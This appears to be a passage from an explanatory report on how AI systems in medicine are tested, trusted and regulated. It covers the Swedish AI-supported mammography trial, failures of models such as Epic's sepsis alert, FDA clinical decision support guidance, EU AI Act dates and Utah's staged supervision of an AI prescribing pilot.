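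One reason is that the AI is wrong unusually often. It erred on a third of the faces in Sümer's experiment and on 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's. The geneticists with probabilities gained 5.6 points overall. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and they had reacted to right and wrong predictions as before, they would have gained 0.95 × 19.0 − 0.05 × 21.3, or about 17 points. But they might have reacted differently, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, as the recruiters with the more accurate AI seem to have done.

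A mistake in a vignette also harms nobody, so a radiologist may take less care, though she may have more time than on a busy ward. She usually can't order another test or ask the patient a question. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a set of experiments on how physicians learn from outcomes that contradict an AI, notes that its participants didn't know whether anyone had validated the system. The researchers think the participants may have assumed it was reliable, as doctors often do when a hospital introduces a new system.

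Finally, participants are usually new to the system. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, two took place in real clinics and one followed clinicians over time. In the study over time, intensive care nurses followed guidelines more closely as the two-week trial went on. Clinicians received no feedback on how well they were doing with the AI in any of the 45 studies. A radiologist who has used the same system for a year may have learned that it often mistakes scars for tumours, and she could then reject that error without a heatmap, even when the confidence score is high.

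## Evidence and rules from systems in use

A trial in a working clinic can measure things that vignettes can't. The best example is a Swedish trial that compared breast screening with and without AI in about 106,000 women.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in Sweden in which two radiologists read each mammogram for half of the women, as is normal there. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 or more, they first read the scan without marks and could then turn on marks showing where the system had found something suspicious. The riskiest 1% also carried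 a flag, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A score of 10 didn't mean that a woman probably had cancer. These are the results for the first 40,000 women screened with AI:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
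| 10, with the extra flag | 490 | 136 | 277.6 |

Radiologists found no cancer in about 93% of the women with a score of 10. But that group, only 7% of all the women, had 85% of the cancers found, so the score worked very well for choosing which scans to send to a second reader.

The table leaves out cancers that everyone missed. If the system gave a cancer a low score and the only radiologist overlooked it, nobody would know until the woman developed symptoms. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the interval cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The numbers of readings and of cancers found at screening come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening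 performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

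Screening with AI found more cancers with no more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers also fell, though the drop could be due to chance. The trial was mainly designed to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly did, since the margin of error allows a rise of up to 18%.

The gap between 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it needs careful interpretation because the total number of cancers also differed. The rates imply about 420 cancers with AI, including 82 interval cancers, and 355 without it, including 93. Because the researchers assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Many of the 65 extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light later without AI, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer early is a benefit, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. Hernström's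 team found that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and that lowest-grade cancers accounted for none of the increase in ductal cancers that had not yet spread. These findings are reassuring, though the trial hasn't established that fewer women will die.

The results also depended on radiologists who often overruled the system. They recalled 189 of the first 490 women with the extra flag, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 false alarms to the AI group's 617, an increase of almost half. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The marks gave the radiologists something to check, and no group saw scores without marks, so the trial doesn't show that a score alone would have been enough.

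### Where the Swedish result applies

The Swedish trial supports using Transpara under similar conditions. Radiologists at one centre read all the scans, which came from one model of machine. The researchers tested one version of Transpara and didn't record the women's ethnicity. Swedish radiologists also recall unusually few women, about 2% in this trial, so a programme that recalls many more might get different results.

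Other studies have found smaller increases in cancer detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compares the Swedish trial's 29% increase with two other results. In one study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by 4%, which could be due to chance. In the other, conducted in South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each scan, AI raised detection by 13.8%. The reviewers combined the three results but advise against using the average, because the studies tested different workflows.

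An average can also hide a weakness within one trial. Radiologists found more cancers overall with AI than without it, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 versus 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no sign that lobular cancers get low scores. But if the system did have trouble with these cancers, even a trial of 106,000 women would be too small to establish it.

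The risk scores shifted in the new setting. The developers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but only 7.2% of the Swedish ones got a 10. A hospital can notice such a shift within weeks, without waiting for diagnoses or knowing how the system works, but it can't tell from the percentage alone whether the system is missing cancers or the women are healthier. Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the software on them. They also say any hospital using such a system needs to monitor its performance.

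### Systems that failed after good test results

The Swedish researchers tested the system where radiologists would use it. Other developers have relied on tests done elsewhere, or on test data that had the same flaw as the training data.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, would have given an AUROC of 0.86. The networks could identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly, and heatmaps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. One network reached an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources but 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

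Calibration checks at the first two hospitals would not have exposed this shortcut, because it worked there. Testing at the third hospital revealed the drop, and the heatmaps and the difference in pneumonia rates helped explain it. Tests at new hospitals also revealed a problem with the COVID-19 networks that Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied in 2021, and swapping side markers helped identify the cause.

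Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a medical records software company, that performed poorly in a later test. The model was supposed to alert staff early to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63 and poor calibration. At the alert level they tested, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

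Wong's team found the fault by testing the model locally, without looking inside it. But a list of the model's inputs would have given hospitals a reason to test it earlier, because one input was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Like the priest's visit in the model that predicts death, an antibiotic order shows that someone has already recognised the problem. Later research at Michigan found that the model did about as well as chance when it had only the information available before doctors ordered a blood culture. Epic later removed antibiotic orders from the inputs and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data.

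A system with a good average record can also fail repeatedly in one specific situation. In 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo's driverless cars passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo's record at the time showed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers had. Cameras on the buses revealed the situation in which the cars were failing, but fixing the problem also required finding its cause. Waymo updated its software, but the district recorded at least five more cases afterwards, and the company recalled the software in December.

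An AI system's written explanation can contain a warning that its advice doesn't reflect. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai reported tests of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it understated the urgency of more than half of the cases that doctors thought needed emergency care. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. A doctor could have caught that mistake by reading the explanation, but a worried patient might have followed the advice. The tests used written cases, so the rate among real users may differ. Finding the pattern required outside testing on cases with known answers.

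### American rules on reviewing a recommendation

American law gives developers a reason to explain their software. Since 2016, some programs that help clinicians make decisions have been exempt from the rules for medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains which ones qualify. A program must meet four conditions:

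1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Much of what the FDA recommends for meeting the fourth condition concerns reliability, although the condition sounds like the critics' demand for an account of why a system decides as it does. Developers should describe the program's general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests. They should include any groups of patients for whom the program is untested or its performance varies widely. They should also identify the inputs and tell the professional when one is missing. The guidance applies even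 to complex and secret software, and the FDA doesn't ask for the internal computation.

A program can have a record of testing and still fail the fourth condition. In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads mammography reports and suggests follow-up care. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance. It fails because the developers don't adequately disclose the inputs, give too little detail about the data, and don't tell doctors which variables most influenced a recommendation.

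A program that fails a condition is still legal, but it counts as a medical device, and the FDA can require its developers to provide evidence that it is safe and effective. Transpara would fail the first condition because it analyses images, however good its explanations were. A sepsis alarm also counts as a device, partly because staff have too little time to review the reasons for it. American law therefore accepts reliance on software when either a professional can check the recommendation or a regulator can check the product.

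The time available to act can affect whether the FDA enforces device rules for a program. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them for a program that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other conditions. The same program would remain a device if it predicted a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. According to National Law Review, the 2026 guidance dropped most of the language that had automatically disqualified time-critical software under the third condition, but made urgency relevant to the fourth.

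This arrangement is sensible, but it depends heavily on professionals' ability to review a recommendation. In experiments, explanations often failed to help clinicians reject wrong advice. A program could give doctors everything on the FDA's list and still mislead them, and under the exemption the FDA wouldn't have examined it beforehand. The guidance isn't binding. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the January revision without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

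### European rules and their dates

The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and lending. Article 13 requires developers to tell the organisations that use a system how accurate it is and which known circumstances could affect its accuracy. Developers must also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

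Neither article requires anyone to know the mechanism. Article 13 comes close to requiring a list of known failure regions, which could be more useful to a hospital than a heatmap for every scan. Article 14 is harder to satisfy in substance, because a radiologist can know about overreliance and still accept a wrong answer.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

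The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the final agreement rejected an industry proposal to regulate AI in medical devices through medical device law alone. But the European Commission has made a similar proposal in a separate reform. Under that proposal, the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems the right to have the organisation explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists no separate date for the article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect is doubtful for now, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and most systems already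 in use then will be exempt.

European data protection law already gives people a similar right when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A confidence score wouldn't meet this standard, however well calibrated, because the ruling protects her ability to contest the decision, not the company's ability to predict the system's errors.

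### Loosening supervision in stages

Regulators can also reduce human oversight of a system as its record grows. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Becker's Hospital Review*, it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews decisions after they are made. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

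Trust here is based on monitored results, and limiting the system to mild treatments keeps the harm from an early mistake low. But even if doctors found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. If the system made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that the first 500 prescriptions included no such mistake. The reviewing doctors may also miss errors, and some harm may appear only after they have finished.

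Researchers in the Swedish trial planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only three cancers per 1,000 women, instead of the usual five. They also tracked the share of women radiologists recalled, because a drop could be an early sign of missed cancers. Utah's doctors could similarly track how often the system prescribes each treatment, and go back to approving every prescription if the pattern changes or the company updates the software.

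Supervisors can learn more from a small sample if they choose cases the system is likely to get wrong. For example, doctors avoid some acne treatments during pregnancy. Suppose a prescribing system never asks about pregnancy, and 1% of its patients are pregnant. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 patients is pregnant, so a doctor could approve all their prescriptions without seeing the problem. Someone who read the system's questions could notice the omission in a minute, and then check the prescriptions of patients who might be pregnant.
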